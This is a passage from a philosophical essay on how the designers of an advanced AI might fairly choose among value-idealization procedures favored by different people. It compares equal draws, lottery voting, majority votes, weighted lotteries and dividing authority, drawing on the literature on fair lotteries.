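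It is harder to see how future people could have a say in the choice. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines an American from 1800 looking at the year 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If only people alive today have a say, later generations will live under a procedure chosen by their equivalent of the people of 1800.

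People who arrive later are a little like Kofi and Lena, who fell in after the first lottery. But the captain can stop holding lotteries once he has thrown the buoy, whereas an AI may use its procedure for centuries while new people keep arriving. If each newcomer is entitled to a new draw, no result will ever be final, but if none is, the first generation decides for everyone else. A procedure that later generations could revise would reduce this problem, which might be a reason to keep irreversible procedures off the list.

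A procedure might also create people while it runs. Suppose B works by simulating the 100 people deliberating for years, in such detail that the simulated people have feelings. Ending the simulation might then be like killing them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI developers should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. B would risk mistreating the simulated people in order to avoid creating an unaligned system.

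Yudkowsky would prefer a non-sentient model. He compares it to imagining how a friend would react, which does not create another person. An approximate prediction, such as that 78% to 82% of people would agree to something, could be good enough. But he worries that requiring the model to be non-sentient could bias the results, for example on what counts as a sentient simulation.

If simulated deliberators turned out to be people, they would have claims against mistreatment. It is less clear that they would have a say in choosing B, because they would not exist unless the designers had already chosen it. Giving them votes would also let designers gain influence by running more copies, since a thousand simulated Nadias could outvote the other 99 people.

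Finally, a person's idealized self is not the real claimant, even though it would know more than the person does now, because it doesn't exist until someone picks a procedure. Nadia's idealized self under A has reflected alone, while the one under B has spent years in discussion with others, so the two may disagree about nearly everything, including whether to use A or B. An idealized self that is only a prediction can't have a claim, and one that is a simulated person has its own claims, not Nadia's.

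That leaves Nadia as she is now. Yudkowsky thinks it would be silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, but he also says that an extrapolation has no moral authority and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. If the designers learn that Nadia would favor A after ten years of reflection, she might want to hear that. But they would still owe the explanation, and the vote if she has a claim to one, to the present Nadia, who favors B.

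## What chances each procedure should get if people are the claimants

Suppose that favoring a procedure gives a person a claim to its use, though it may not. The 100 people then have equally strong claims, and the designers can satisfy only some of them, so under Broome's theory each person should get an equal chance. If people instead have a claim to an equal say, A, B and C should get quite different chances. Claims to protection from harm or to a justification don't determine the chances, because the designers satisfy the first by changing the list and the second by explaining their choice.

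### The odds in the example

Let a, b and c be the chances that the AI uses A, B and C. Someone who favors A then has chance a of getting it, and the same goes for B and C. For all 100 people to have equal chances, a, b and c must be equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/3. An equal draw among procedures therefore gives people equal chances even if no procedure has a claim. On average, 60 × 1/3 + 30 × 1/3 + 10 × 1/3, or about 33 people, get the procedure they favor.

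In this draw, each of A's 60 supporters has the same 1/3 chance of getting what they want as each of C's ten. Supporters don't have to divide a procedure's chance among themselves, because if the AI uses A, all 60 get what they want. So the draw isn't biased toward C just because C gets six times as much chance per supporter as A.

The complaint makes more sense if the designers owe people equal influence over the choice. But then the equal draw fails for the simpler reason that it gives nobody any influence. Its odds would be the same even if 98 people favored A and one person each favored B and C.

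In a draw among people, each person has a 1/100 chance of deciding which procedure the AI uses. A person's chance of getting the procedure they favor is 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on how many people favor it, so on average 60 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.1 = 46 people get the procedure they favor.

The designers could also give each person one vote and use the procedure with the most votes. Procedure A would certainly win, and 60 people would get what they favor.

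| Method | A's supporters | B's supporters | C's supporters | Average number who get their procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal draw among procedures | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 33.3 |
| Draw among people | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 46 |
| Most votes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The order in the last column does not depend on the numbers 60, 30 and 10. If the shares of people who favor A, B and C are x, y and z, the average share who get their procedure in a draw among people is x² + y² + z², which is never more than the largest share or less than 1/3.

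### Castaways on two islands

Philosophers have argued for decades about a choice with a similar structure. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined that he could save either five strangers or one other stranger. He said he would toss a coin to give all six the same chance of survival.

Walden (2014), in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, compares ways of choosing whom to rescue. Three castaways are on one island and two are on another, and a rescuer can reach only one island before a monster kills everyone on the other. She could draw one of the two islands, which gives each castaway a 1/2 chance of rescue and corresponds to an equal draw among procedures. She could draw one of the five castaways and go to that person's island, which gives the people on the larger island a 3/5 chance and those on the smaller one a 2/5 chance. This corresponds to a draw among people.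 She could also save the three, which corresponds to using the procedure with the most votes.

The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that tossing a coin treats a choice between one person and five just like a choice between one and one. Walden reads her as saying that drawing lots between islands shows equal respect to the islands and not to the people on them. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that islands, or procedures, have claims. But Taurek is concerned with the castaways, and islands get equal chances only because nobody is on both, so equal chances for islands are also equal chances for people.

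Walden himself thinks the rescuer should save the three, and that fairness does not stand in the way. Suppose she knows how many people are on each island but nothing else about them. From her point of view, any given castaway has a 3/5 chance of being on the larger island, so if she saves the three, everyone has the same 3/5 chance. If she draws castaways, everyone has a chance of

3/5 × 3/5 + 2/5 × 2/5 = 13/25.

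If she draws islands, everyone has a chance of 1/2. Since every method gives the castaways equal chances from this point of view, Walden concludes that the methods are equally fair and that the good of saving more people breaks the tie.

The same reasoning applies to someone who knows that the 100 people split 60, 30 and 10 among three procedures but does not know which one she favors. Her chance of getting her procedure is 0.6 if the designers count votes, 0.46 if they draw a person at random and 1/3 if they draw a procedure at random. The 0.46 here and the 13/25 in the island case are both the sum of the squared group shares.

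But the argument is weaker for procedures than for islands. A castaway could easily have washed up on the other shore, whereas Nadia favors B because of the religious community she belongs to, and it would be odd to tell her that she lost a lottery by belonging to it. Walden also restricts the argument to cases where the rescuer knows nothing morally relevant about the castaways. He says the choice would be very different if the people on the smaller island had long been neglected because there were so few of them. The designers may well know something like that about C's ten supporters.

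Others doubt that chances are the right thing to equalize. *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (2007) argues that we should distribute the good of being saved, not the chance of it. In *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, Saunders (2009) replies to such critics and defends giving larger groups better odds as fair.

### Whether counting people equally favors the larger number

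Derek Parfit replied to Taurek that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." If this is right, and if the 100 people have equal claims to have their favored procedures used, the designers should use A.

In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) argues that the conclusion does not follow. He compares moral principles to voting rules and borrows a condition called anonymity, which requires that swapping two voters' preferences not change the result. Majority rule meets this condition, and so does a unanimity rule, which gives every voter the same veto. Muñoz thinks Taurek's view is like the unanimity rule, because it lets no number of people on one side outweigh a single person on the other. He also notes that Taurek said only what he himself would do, and never that a rescuer must toss a coin.

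All the methods in our example satisfy anonymity. If one of A's supporters and one of C's swap opinions, the numbers are still 60, 30 and 10, and the odds do not change. So anonymity rules out giving the designers' friends extra lots, but it does not determine whether the designers should draw procedures, draw people or count votes.

Kamm would add that a person's preference must be able to make a difference. It always does in the draw among people, where each new supporter raises a procedure's chance by one percentage point, but in a vote it does so only when the numbers are close. If 15 of A's supporters moved to B, the two would tie, and A would lose only if a sixteenth moved too.

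Muñoz replies that this requirement, which voting theorists call responsiveness, goes beyond equality. If a group needs a two-thirds majority to change anything, one person's change of mind will often make no difference, yet the rule treats all members alike. Muñoz seems right about equality. But if people have a claim to a say, the way of choosing seems to need some responsiveness, because an opinion that could never affect the result is not much of a say. The equal draw among procedures therefore cannot satisfy this claim, even though it treats everyone alike.

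Kamm also has an argument that does not depend on voting. Suppose we can save only Al, only Bob, or both Bob and Cait.

1. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, since it is better for Cait and no worse for anyone else.
2. Saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving only Al.
3. Therefore, saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Al.

Muñoz thinks Taurek should reject step 2. Bob's death and Al's death may be "on a par", meaning that neither is worse but they are bad in different ways, since one is a loss to Bob and the other to Al. If two options are on a par, slightly improving one need not make it better than the other. For example, someone who finds careers in law and music hard to rank might still find them hard to rank after a law firm offers a slightly higher salary.

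If the losses people suffer when an AI uses the wrong procedure are on a par in this way, we cannot conclude from the numbers alone that using A is better than using B. This is harder to believe with 60 people against ten than with two against one, and Muñoz himself finds Taurek's view extreme.

Another argument is that helping more people comes closer to equality. Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman imagine a commander with enough armor for only one of two outposts, one with a single soldier and the other with five. Ideally all six would get armor, and they think that giving it to the five comes closest to this. Muñoz points out that familiar measures of inequality do not support this claim. The philosopher Larry Temkin's measure adds up the differences between every pair of people. The total is five whichever outpost gets the armor, and zero if neither does.

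On this measure, our designers should even prefer the least popular procedure. If the AI uses A, there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs in which one person gets the procedure they favor and the other does not. If it uses B, there are 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs, and if it uses C, only 10 × 90 = 900. Hsieh and his coauthors would not accept this conclusion, because by equality they mean a duty to spread goods as widely as possible. Muñoz replies that a theory can count people as equals without including such a duty.

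### Lottery voting

The draw among people is familiar in political theory, and Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, calls it lottery voting. Everyone votes for the option they favor, and one vote picked at random decides the outcome. Saunders argues that this is democratic, since the decision responds to people's wishes, and that it gives everyone an equal chance of influencing the decision. So people can believe in democracy and political equality without believing in majority rule.

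His main example is a society where three-quarters are economizers, who always want the cheaper policy, and one-quarter are aesthetes, who would pay more for beauty and a clean environment. If there are four decisions, majority rule gives all of them to the economizers. A coin toss for each decision would give the aesthetes about two, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Lottery voting would give them one on average.

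Saunders grants that majority rule may satisfy more people in total. Suppose a group of five and a group of three disagree about eight decisions. If the five always win, each gets their way eight times, for a total of 40. If the five win five decisions and the three win three, the total is 5 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 34, but everyone gets their way sometimes. He thinks this is better than the majority winning every time.

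This reasoning assumes a series of decisions, but the designers choose a value-idealization procedure once, and that choice affects everything the AI does. After a single draw among people, C's ten supporters have a 90% chance of never getting their way on anything that depends on the choice. A new draw before every major decision would help them, but over ten draws there would still be about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that C never comes up.

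Repeated draws could also lead to incoherent policies. The AI might build the large dam under A and then, after another draw, plan the valley's future under C as though the dam should never have been built. Saunders answers a similar objection by suggesting that closely linked issues be decided in one vote and that a result be protected from reversal for a set period. He adds that majority rule can be inconsistent too, since different majorities might favor lower taxes, more money for schools and more money for defense when the budget allows only two of these.

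Saunders recommends lottery voting only when majority rule would shut out a persistent minority, the conflict is about interests instead of facts, and no option is terrible. Victor's hopes for his land fit this description better than Nadia's belief that B is the most reliable procedure. If Nadia's question has a correct answer, a vote has an advantage over a lottery. Suppose 101 people each have an independent 55% chance of identifying the better of two procedures. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, but a person drawn at random only 55% of the time. An idealizing subjectivist might deny that there is a correct answer, in which case the vote loses this advantage.

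Saunders would let courts strike out terrible options, and he suggests giving no chance to any option below a minimum level of support, such as 10%. C has exactly 10%. If one of its supporters switched to B and the designers drew only among the remaining 91 votes, A's chance would rise to 60/91, or about 66%, and B's to 31/91, or about 34%. C's nine other supporters would lose their whole chance because one person changed their mind, so a threshold gives some people much more influence than others at the margin.

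Another objection, which Saunders takes seriously, is that lottery voting gives people less reason to compromise, because any group might get everything it wants. Supporters of A and B might both be content with a version of A that lets people reflect with others, but each group could prefer to take its chances in the lottery.

### When people accept more than one procedure

So far, each person has favored exactly one procedure. Suppose instead that C's ten supporters like B just as much as C. An equal draw among procedures would no longer give people equal chances. These ten would have a 2/3 chance of getting a procedure they favor, while everyone else would still have a 1/3 chance.

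Let a, b and c again be the procedures' chances. A's supporters then have chance a of getting a procedure they support, B's original supporters have chance b, and the other ten have chance b + c. These are equal only if c is 0 and A and B each get 1/2. Nobody can complain specifically about C getting no chance, since everyone who likes C likes B equally well.

Sometimes equal chances are impossible. Suppose five of the ten people like both B and C, and the other five like only C. If B's and C's other supporters each have some chance of getting what they want, the five flexible people have the sum of those chances, so they always do better. Everyone is treated alike only if none of the procedures is used.

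Vong (2020), in *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries*, calls such situations overlap cases and argues that no earlier weighted lottery handles them adequately. He proposes the exclusive composition-sensitive lottery, which works as follows when applied to procedures.

1. Everyone starts with the same weight, which is 1/100 in our example.
2. Someone who accepts only one procedure gives it all of their weight.
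3. Someone who accepts several divides their weight among them. For each of these procedures, count the supporters who do not accept all the others that this person accepts. The procedure's share of the weight is proportional to that count.
4. Each procedure's chance is the total weight it receives. If the draw selects a procedure whose supporters all accept another one that has more supporters, hold the draw again among the procedures that all of those supporters accept.

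Step 3 is based on the idea that where a person's weight goes matters to some people. In the original overlap case, the ten flexible people can give their weight to B or C. Where it goes matters to 30 of B's 40 supporters, because they do not accept C. It makes no difference to C's ten supporters, who all accept B as well. The counts are therefore 30 for B and 0 for C, so all of the ten people's weight goes to B. This gives A a chance of 0.6, B a chance of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and C no chance.

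In the harder case, where five people accept only C, the counts for the five flexible people are 30 for B and 5 for C, so they give 6/7 of their weight to B and 1/7 to C. B's chance is 0.3 + 0.05 × 6/7, or about 0.343, and C's is 0.05 + 0.05 × 1/7, or about 0.057. A still gets 0.6. The flexible people have a 0.4 chance of getting a procedure they accept, while the five who accept only C have a chance of less than 0.06, though each of the 100 people put the same weight into the lottery.

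### Criticism of Vong's lottery

Vong wants his lottery to balance two kinds of fairness. Comparative fairness concerns how people's chances compare, and absolute fairness concerns how many claims the distributor satisfies and how fully. Hausman (2022), in *Constrained Fairness in Distribution*, objects to how Vong combines them.

In his example, four people have equal claims, which we can imagine are claims to the use of procedures. Ann and Bill accept only procedure P and give it all of their weight. Diane accepts only procedure Q and gives it all of hers. Chuck accepts both, and gives 2/3 of his weight to P and 1/3 to Q. P's chance is therefore 1/4 × (1 + 1 + 2/3) = 2/3, and Diane has a 1/3 chance of getting Q.

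Suppose we now add procedure R, which only Ann and Bill accept, and procedure S, which only Bill and Chuck accept. Neither should ever win, since P satisfies everyone that either would satisfy, plus one more person. But adding them changes how Bill and Chuck divide their weight. Once the lottery transfers R's and S's chances to P, P has a chance of 11/16 and Q has 5/16. Adding two procedures that the lottery would never select has lowered Diane's chance from about 33% to about 31%.

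Hausman finds this implausible, because groups matter here only to show which people the distributor can help together. The designers could avoid the problem by deleting R and S before calculating anything, but he says this does not explain why the method was sensitive to them.

He also doubts that any single formula can balance the two kinds of fairness. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and a distributor can help the first 500, the last 500, or everyone except the first and last person. Splitting the chances evenly between the two groups of 500 gives everyone a 1/2 chance. By Hausman's figures, Vong's lottery gives the group of 998 about a 96% chance, though applying the rule gives about 99.6%. Either way, the first and last person have almost no chance. Hausman thinks the distributor should simply help the 998 if the good is a lifesaving medicine, but that equal treatment may matter more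 if it is a seat at a presidential inauguration.

A value-idealization procedure could resemble either case. If A and B differ mainly in whether people lose their homes, the number of people affected seems more important than equal odds. If they differ mainly in whose way of thinking the AI treats as authoritative, the case is closer to the inauguration. Hausman would advise working out what each kind of fairness recommends and then looking at what is at stake.

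Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, criticize Vong's reason for preferring his lottery to Jens Timmermann's. In Timmermann's lottery, a rescuer draws one person, then draws again among those she can save together with that person, and so on. In one case, she can save either of two groups of 500 or any two of the 1,000 people. Timmermann's lottery then makes it slightly more likely than not that she saves only two, which Vong calls deeply implausible. Vong's lottery gives the groups of 500 a combined chance of about 67%. But Tank and colleagues calculate that this chance falls to about 25% if she can save any three people instead of any two, so Vong's lottery has the same fault.

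They show that an apparently modest requirement also fails, namely that a larger group should always have a better chance than a smaller one. Suppose there are six people and five procedures. Four of the procedures each suit three of the first four people, leaving out a different person each time, and the fifth suits only the last two people. If everyone has an equal influence on the odds, the fifth procedure gets a 1/3 chance. The other four split the remaining 2/3 equally, so each gets only 1/6, even though each suits three people rather than two.

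Tank and colleagues recommend measuring absolute fairness by degree. They divide the average number of people a lottery satisfies by the largest number who could all be satisfied at once, which is 60 in our original overlap case.

| Method | Chances of A, B and C | Average number satisfied | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal draw among procedures | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 36.7 | 0.61 |
| Equal chances for people | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50 | 0.83 |
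| Vong's lottery | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 52 | 0.87 |
| Procedure with the most supporters | 1, 0, 0 | 60 | 1 |

Vong's lottery does only slightly better than equal chances, and it gives the 40 people who accept B a 40% chance instead of 50%. In *Measuring a Neglected Type of Lottery Unfairness*, Vong (2017) describes a claimant who gets a 40% chance when 50% would be fairest, and calls this less than ideally fair to the claimant. The people who accept B could make that complaint only if 50% would be fairest in their case. Broome's account of equal claims implies that it would be, but Vong's lottery implies that it would not.

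### Near-copies

Splitting procedure A into several versions raises the chance that one of them is chosen in an equal draw among procedures, but not in a draw among people, because A's 60 supporters still have 60 lots in total.

Equal chances for people are less secure when a procedure is split into versions. If all 60 of A's supporters accept both A1 and A2, each supporter's chance is the sum of the two versions' chances. Equality then requires the versions to share 1/3, so the split has no effect. But if 35 accept only A1 and 25 accept only A2, there are four groups with different wishes, so each procedure gets 1/4 and the two versions of A together get 1/2. This change at least reflects what the 100 people accept. The designers would have to ask whether the difference between A1 and A2 matters to A's supporters, and they could not settle that by rewriting the list of procedures.

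Near-copies can also distort a vote. If the designers split A into three versions and 20 people vote for each, B wins with 30 votes, even though 60 people prefer every version of A to B. The designers could prevent this by letting people vote for every procedure they accept. Each version of A would then get 60 votes.

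## Whether people's claims require a lottery

Even if each of the 100 people has an equally strong claim to the use of the procedure they favor, the designers may not owe them a lottery. As Piller presents Broome's view, lotteries are only for goods that we cannot usefully divide and that are too valuable to withhold. A single dose of a drug is such a good, but the use of a value-idealization procedure is less clearly one.

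### Dividing authority among the procedures

Sharadin counts a good as divisible if its parts are still good. A slice of pie is worth having, but half a donor heart is useless to a patient. He adds that divisibility depends on what the good is used for. A sum of $1,000 is indivisible for someone who needs exactly that much for life-saving treatment, and a heart is divisible for researchers who can work just as well with half of one.

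A single expression covers both kinds of good in Sharadin's version of Broome's theory. Let S(x) be the strength of x's claim, let T be the total strength of everyone's claims, and let P be the number of equal parts we can divide the good into without making the parts worthless. If P is greater than 1, the number of parts x should get is

S(x) / T × P.

If P is 1, the same expression gives x's chance in a lottery. Broome's theory therefore calls for a lottery only when P is 1, and we need to know P for the use of a value-idealization procedure.

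Suppose the AI spends a yearly budget on the valley. The designers could let A, B and C each direct a third of it. Everyone would get a third of what they claim, which is perfectly fair, however many supporters each procedure has. If people instead have a claim to an equal say, each person should direct 1% of the budget, so A would direct 60%.

Dividing the budget can do as much good as a lottery. Suppose each person gets a benefit of 10 if their favored procedure directs the whole budget, and 3.33 if it directs a third. Dividing the budget gives 100 people 3.33 each, or 333 in total. A lottery with equal chances gives 10 to about 33 people on average, also 333 in total, but everyone else gets nothing. If dividing the budget wasted money, so that each person got only 2, the total would fall to 200. The designers would then have to judge whether avoiding the unfairness of a lottery is worth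 a loss of 133.

Some decisions are harder to divide. There is only one river, and if A used its share of the budget to build a dam and C used its share to demolish it, everyone would lose. The designers could instead average the recommendations, weighted by supporters. If A recommends a dam 40 meters high, B 20 meters and C none, the average is 0.6 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 30 meters. But a 30-meter dam might flood the same homes as a 40-meter one. Taking the middle recommendation avoids such pointless averages, but it follows only one procedure. With one vote per procedure, B wins whenever its recommendation falls between the other two. With one vote per supporter, A always wins, since it has more than half the votes.

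Divisibility also depends on what people want from a procedure. If Nadia wants her religious community to be able to work out its values together, a third of the budget may be enough. If she thinks people can live well only when the whole valley does this, giving B a third of the authority will not give her a third of what she wants.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein has proposed a division on a larger scale. In his talk *A Thousand AI Constitutions*, he criticizes training the most advanced AI models under one "constitution" written by a single company. He would deploy many AIs shaped by different value systems, because he thinks a single constitution concentrates moral authority and could cause all the AIs to fail in the same way. His reasons don't depend on anyone having a claim, but if people do have claims, his proposal would go some way toward satisfying them. A's supporters could use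 AIs that follow A, and C's supporters could use AIs that follow C.

This would work well for matters that mostly affect the user, but the valley's residents would still lose their homes if a neighbor's AI built the dam. Someone would have to limit what each AI could do to other people, and A, B and C might recommend different limits. Dividing authority can therefore shrink the indivisible part of the choice without eliminating it.

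### Using no procedure

Broome thinks it is perfectly fair to give a good to no one, so the designers could consider using none of the procedures. They could decide not to build the AI, or build one that acts on people's present wishes. Either way, they would treat all 100 people alike.

But the effects would not be neutral. Without the AI, nobody dams the river, which is what C would have recommended, so on the dam C's ten supporters would get the same result as if they had won a lottery. The residents upstream would keep their homes, and if the lower town floods every few years, it would go on flooding. Withholding the procedures is therefore fair if people's claims are to the use of a procedure, but it can be quite unfair if their claims are to safety.

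Piller argues that withholding a drug from both Ruth and Sam is wrong because of the Pareto principle, on which we should make things better for some people when nobody ends up worse off. If the hospital cures Ruth, Sam is no worse off than if it had poured the drug away. But the principle may not apply to the AI, because if the AI uses A, the people it floods will be worse off than if nobody had built it. The designers would have to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses. The gains could still be much larger, especially if the AI could cure diseases while it was deciding about dams.

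Like Piller's competing companies, two rival states might prefer having no AI to drawing lots if each expected the other's favored procedure to put it at a permanent disadvantage. The designers could also use withholding as a threat, refusing to start the AI until all 100 people agree on a procedure, just as a parent can threaten to cancel an outing unless the children agree on where to go. That might encourage a compromise, but it would also give every person a veto, and those who mind least about going without the AI could hold out for the largest concessions.

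### Hooker's medicine case

If the designers do hold a lottery, they may have to decide how to treat people whose claims differ in strength. Hooker argues that weighted lotteries can be unfair. In his example, one person needs a medicine to save her life, and another needs it to save his little finger. If a life is about a thousand times as important as a finger, a weighted lottery gives her a 999/1000 chance and him a 1/1000 chance. Hooker thinks it is completely fair to give her the medicine and sees no reason to take even a small risk that she loses.

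Piller agrees that she should get the medicine, but he thinks the example is misleading because the total benefit also depends greatly on who gets it. He prefers a case in which the total benefit is the same whoever gets it. Two people finish a job early, and one can go home. If one did far more of the work, it seems unfair to hold a lottery that might send the person who did less home. But if one did only slightly more, Piller thinks a weighted lottery is a good idea.

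His explanation is that both options can be unfair. If we let the stronger claim win, the other person loses a chance. If we hold a lottery, the weaker claim might win. When the claims call for chances of 51% and 49%, taking away the 49% chance is seriously unfair, while satisfying the slightly weaker claim is only slightly unfair. When they call for 90% and 10%, taking away the 10% chance is less unfair, and sending home the person who did a ninth as much work would be very unfair.

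Piller says that comparing these losses takes ethical judgment, which Broome's theory does not supply. A simple model, which is not Piller's, can show what the judgment involves. Let p be the stronger claim's share of the total strength and let q = 1 − p be the weaker claim's share. We can measure the unfairness of an outcome by the strength of the claim that goes unsatisfied. Letting the stronger claim win has an unfairness of q. A weighted lottery has an average unfairness of p × q + q × p = 2pq, which is greater by

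2pq − q = q(2p − 1).

But the lottery also gives the weaker claimant a chance of q. Suppose losing a chance matters w times as much as leaving an equal amount of a claim unsatisfied. Then the lottery is fairer if wq > q(2p − 1), that is, if w > 2p − 1.

With w = 0.5, we should hold a lottery at 51% and 49%, where 2p − 1 is 0.02, but not at 90% and 10%, where it is 0.8. In Hooker's case, 2p − 1 is 0.998, so only someone who thinks that lost chances matter about as much as unsatisfied claims would hold a lottery.

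Hooker could say that w is always 0, so that the stronger claim wins however small the difference. Broome objects that if a lottery were fair only between exactly equal claims, the slightest difference in strength would outweigh all the fairness a lottery provides, and he thinks fairness matters more than that. Piller finds this convincing but admits that it may beg the question, since Hooker's defenders deny that a lottery between slightly unequal claims is fair.

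### A procedure that is probably much worse

Suppose five of A's supporters switch to procedure E, which works out people's values from their social media posts. It is cheap, but the designers think it would probably mistake angry outbursts for settled convictions and do great harm. E has a 5% chance of being chosen if the lottery draws among people, and a 25% chance if it draws equally among the four procedures.

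The man who might lose his finger has a weak claim to the medicine, but E's supporters may have claims as strong as anyone else's, even though E is a bad procedure. Voters do not lose their votes by supporting a foolish policy, and if favoring a procedure gives a person a claim to its use, it isn't obvious why favoring a bad one should give a weaker claim. If all 100 claims are equally strong, Piller's answer to Hooker doesn't apply, and fairness alone would give E a chance.

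The designers can leave E out for other reasons. If E might get people killed, the people at risk have claims to protection that are much stronger than anyone's claim to a favored procedure. This is like the medicine case, where lives are weighed against something much less important.

Even without such claims, the cost of a bad result can outweigh fairness. Say that A, B and C are each worth 10 to the group, that having no AI is worth 0, and that E is worth v. The draw among people is then worth

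0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × v.

If v is 6, the draw is worth 9.8, so including E lowers its value by only 0.2, and the designers might accept that for fairness. If v is below −190, the draw is worse than having no AI at all. This can happen even if the designers are unsure about E. Suppose E has a 10% chance of being worth 20 and a 90% chance of being worth −300. Then v is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 300 = −268, and the draw is worth −3.9. E's five supporters could still say that leaving E out is unfair to them, and the designers might have to admit it and leave E out anyway.

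Broome thinks we should weigh the fairness of holding a lottery against the fairness of the outcome. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, accepts that having a chance partly satisfies a claim, but he thinks fairness in outcome always comes first, so a chance matters only when outcomes are equally fair. In our model, this priority makes w so small that we should hold a lottery only if p is exactly 1/2. Piller says his interpretation of Broome also answers Lazenby, but he doesn't elaborate. Broome's complaint about slight differences would apply here too, since a person with 49% of the total claim strength would get no chance.

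Lazenby's rule supports dividing authority wherever possible, because equal shares give a fairer outcome than any lottery. The rule does not help the designers exclude E, because it also concerns claims and not the quality of procedures. On Temkin's measure of inequality, E would even be the fairest choice, with 5 × 95 = 475 unequal pairs of people compared with 900 for C. The case against E has to depend on the harm it would do.

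### Measuring the strength of claims

Piller and Sharadin both discuss James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood's practical objection to weighted lotteries. Suppose one patient needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his arm. The second patient should have a better chance of getting it than he would if he stood to lose only a finger, but Kirkpatrick and Eastwood think it is almost impossible to calculate how much better. They argue that since fairness cannot require the impossible, it cannot require weighted lotteries.

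Sharadin replies that if this objection works, it works just as well against dividing money or grain in proportion to people's claims, which hardly anyone thinks is a mistake. He also points out that we only need to know the relative strength of claims. If two patients will both die without the medicine, we can give them equal chances without putting a number on the value of a life.

Sharadin's main reply is that a requirement can be correct even if we cannot follow it exactly. On one view of rational belief, people should update their degrees of belief by a precise mathematical rule. A baseball fan who knows only that she is more confident that the Mets will lose than that they will win cannot apply the rule precisely. We would conclude that she needs a rough approximation, not that the rule is wrong. Sharadin thinks we could similarly develop rough rules for fairness if we could never measure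 claims accurately.

Piller suggests that there may be no precise answer. He would guess that someone who might lose an arm should have between about a 75% and a 98% chance of winning a lottery against someone who might lose a finger. To hold the lottery, we could pick the chance at random from this range. But if every number in the range is equally likely, this is the same as giving the first person an 86.5% chance, the midpoint of the range. Piller's method therefore still uses a precise weight, but nobody has to defend it as the correct one.

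If people's claims to a say are equal, the designers may not need weights, because they already know the claims' relative strengths. They would need weights only if some people had stronger claims because they had more at stake. The designers can also exclude E without measuring exactly how bad it is, if they are confident that its harm would matter far more than five people's wish to have it used. A doctor can likewise put saving a life before saving a finger without knowing whether the life matters 1,000 or 5,000 times as much.

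### Fumagalli's case against lotteries

If rough comparisons are often good enough, perhaps we should usually just satisfy the strongest claims. *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* (Fumagalli 2021) argues for this in medicine. Fumagalli thinks that in most cases some direct method, such as one based on medical need and the chance of recovery, is better than a lottery. He doesn't think every direct method is better, since doctors could use racist criteria.

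A common argument for lotteries is that they are fair when claims are tied. Fumagalli replies that exact ties are rare because so many factors affect the strength of a patient's claim. Two people's lives can be equally valuable even if one has a stronger claim to a ventilator. When claims are tied, he doubts that a lottery is the only justified way to break the tie, since other arbitrary ways of picking someone might also be acceptable.

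Another argument for lotteries is that they are quick and cheap, but to run a weighted lottery, doctors must find out how much stronger one claim is than another, which can take longer than finding out which is strongest. Fumagalli also says that when claims are only roughly equal, supporters of lotteries assume, without showing, that a patient with a slightly weaker claim is owed a 49% chance. He adds that they never explain how close two claims must be to count as roughly equal. The simple model above has the same gap, because it does not determine what w should be.

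He also considers the suggestion that people should choose at random when they are unsure what is morally right. He answers that they can often gather more information and need to identify only the main reasons on each side.

These arguments are less convincing when applied to the AI's designers. Patients' claims are rarely tied because they depend on medical details, but people's claims to an equal say all have the same source, so it is no coincidence that they are equal. Doctors can order another test, but more information may not help the designers much, because they might know everything about how A and B work and still disagree about whether people should reflect alone.

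Even so, Fumagalli's conclusion might be right for the designers. Equal claims to a say do not require a lottery if a vote would satisfy them. The case for a lottery is stronger when people have equal claims to the use of their favored procedures, the designers cannot divide authority, and no procedure on the list is much worse than the others. But that case also assumes that favoring a procedure gives a person a claim, which Victor's and Nadia's examples gave us reason to doubt.

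### One draw and repeated allocations

Some recent arguments for randomness in AI systems start from Broome's theory, but they concern decisions that organizations make repeatedly. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, discuss jobs, medical treatment and welfare benefits. Employers often use software to rank applicants and interview only those at the top. Jain and colleagues object that this overrides the claims of people just below the cutoff and treats uncertain predictions as certain.

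They are especially concerned about people whom every decision-maker rejects. They report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies buy hiring tools from the same vendor, so one mistaken prediction could keep an applicant out of many jobs. Suppose four employers each interview 25 of the same 100 applicants, who all have equally strong claims. If the employers use the same ranking, 75 people get no interviews. If each employer holds its own lottery, about 32 people (100 × 0.75⁴) get none on average.

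To limit the loss of expected benefit, Jain and colleagues recommend partial lotteries. An employer with 80 applicants and 20 interviews could give ten interviews to the strongest candidates and hold a weighted lottery for the other ten among the next 20. This also deals with Hooker's objection, because people with very strong claims are always selected and those with very weak ones are left out. In simulations with more than two decision-makers and claims that followed a bell curve, giving up about 2% of the expected benefit led to a drop of more than 20% in the share of people whom everyone rejected.

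They also tested their methods on Swiss data about unemployed people, aiming to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time. Randomizing half of the places among people near the cutoff reduced this by only 0.8%.

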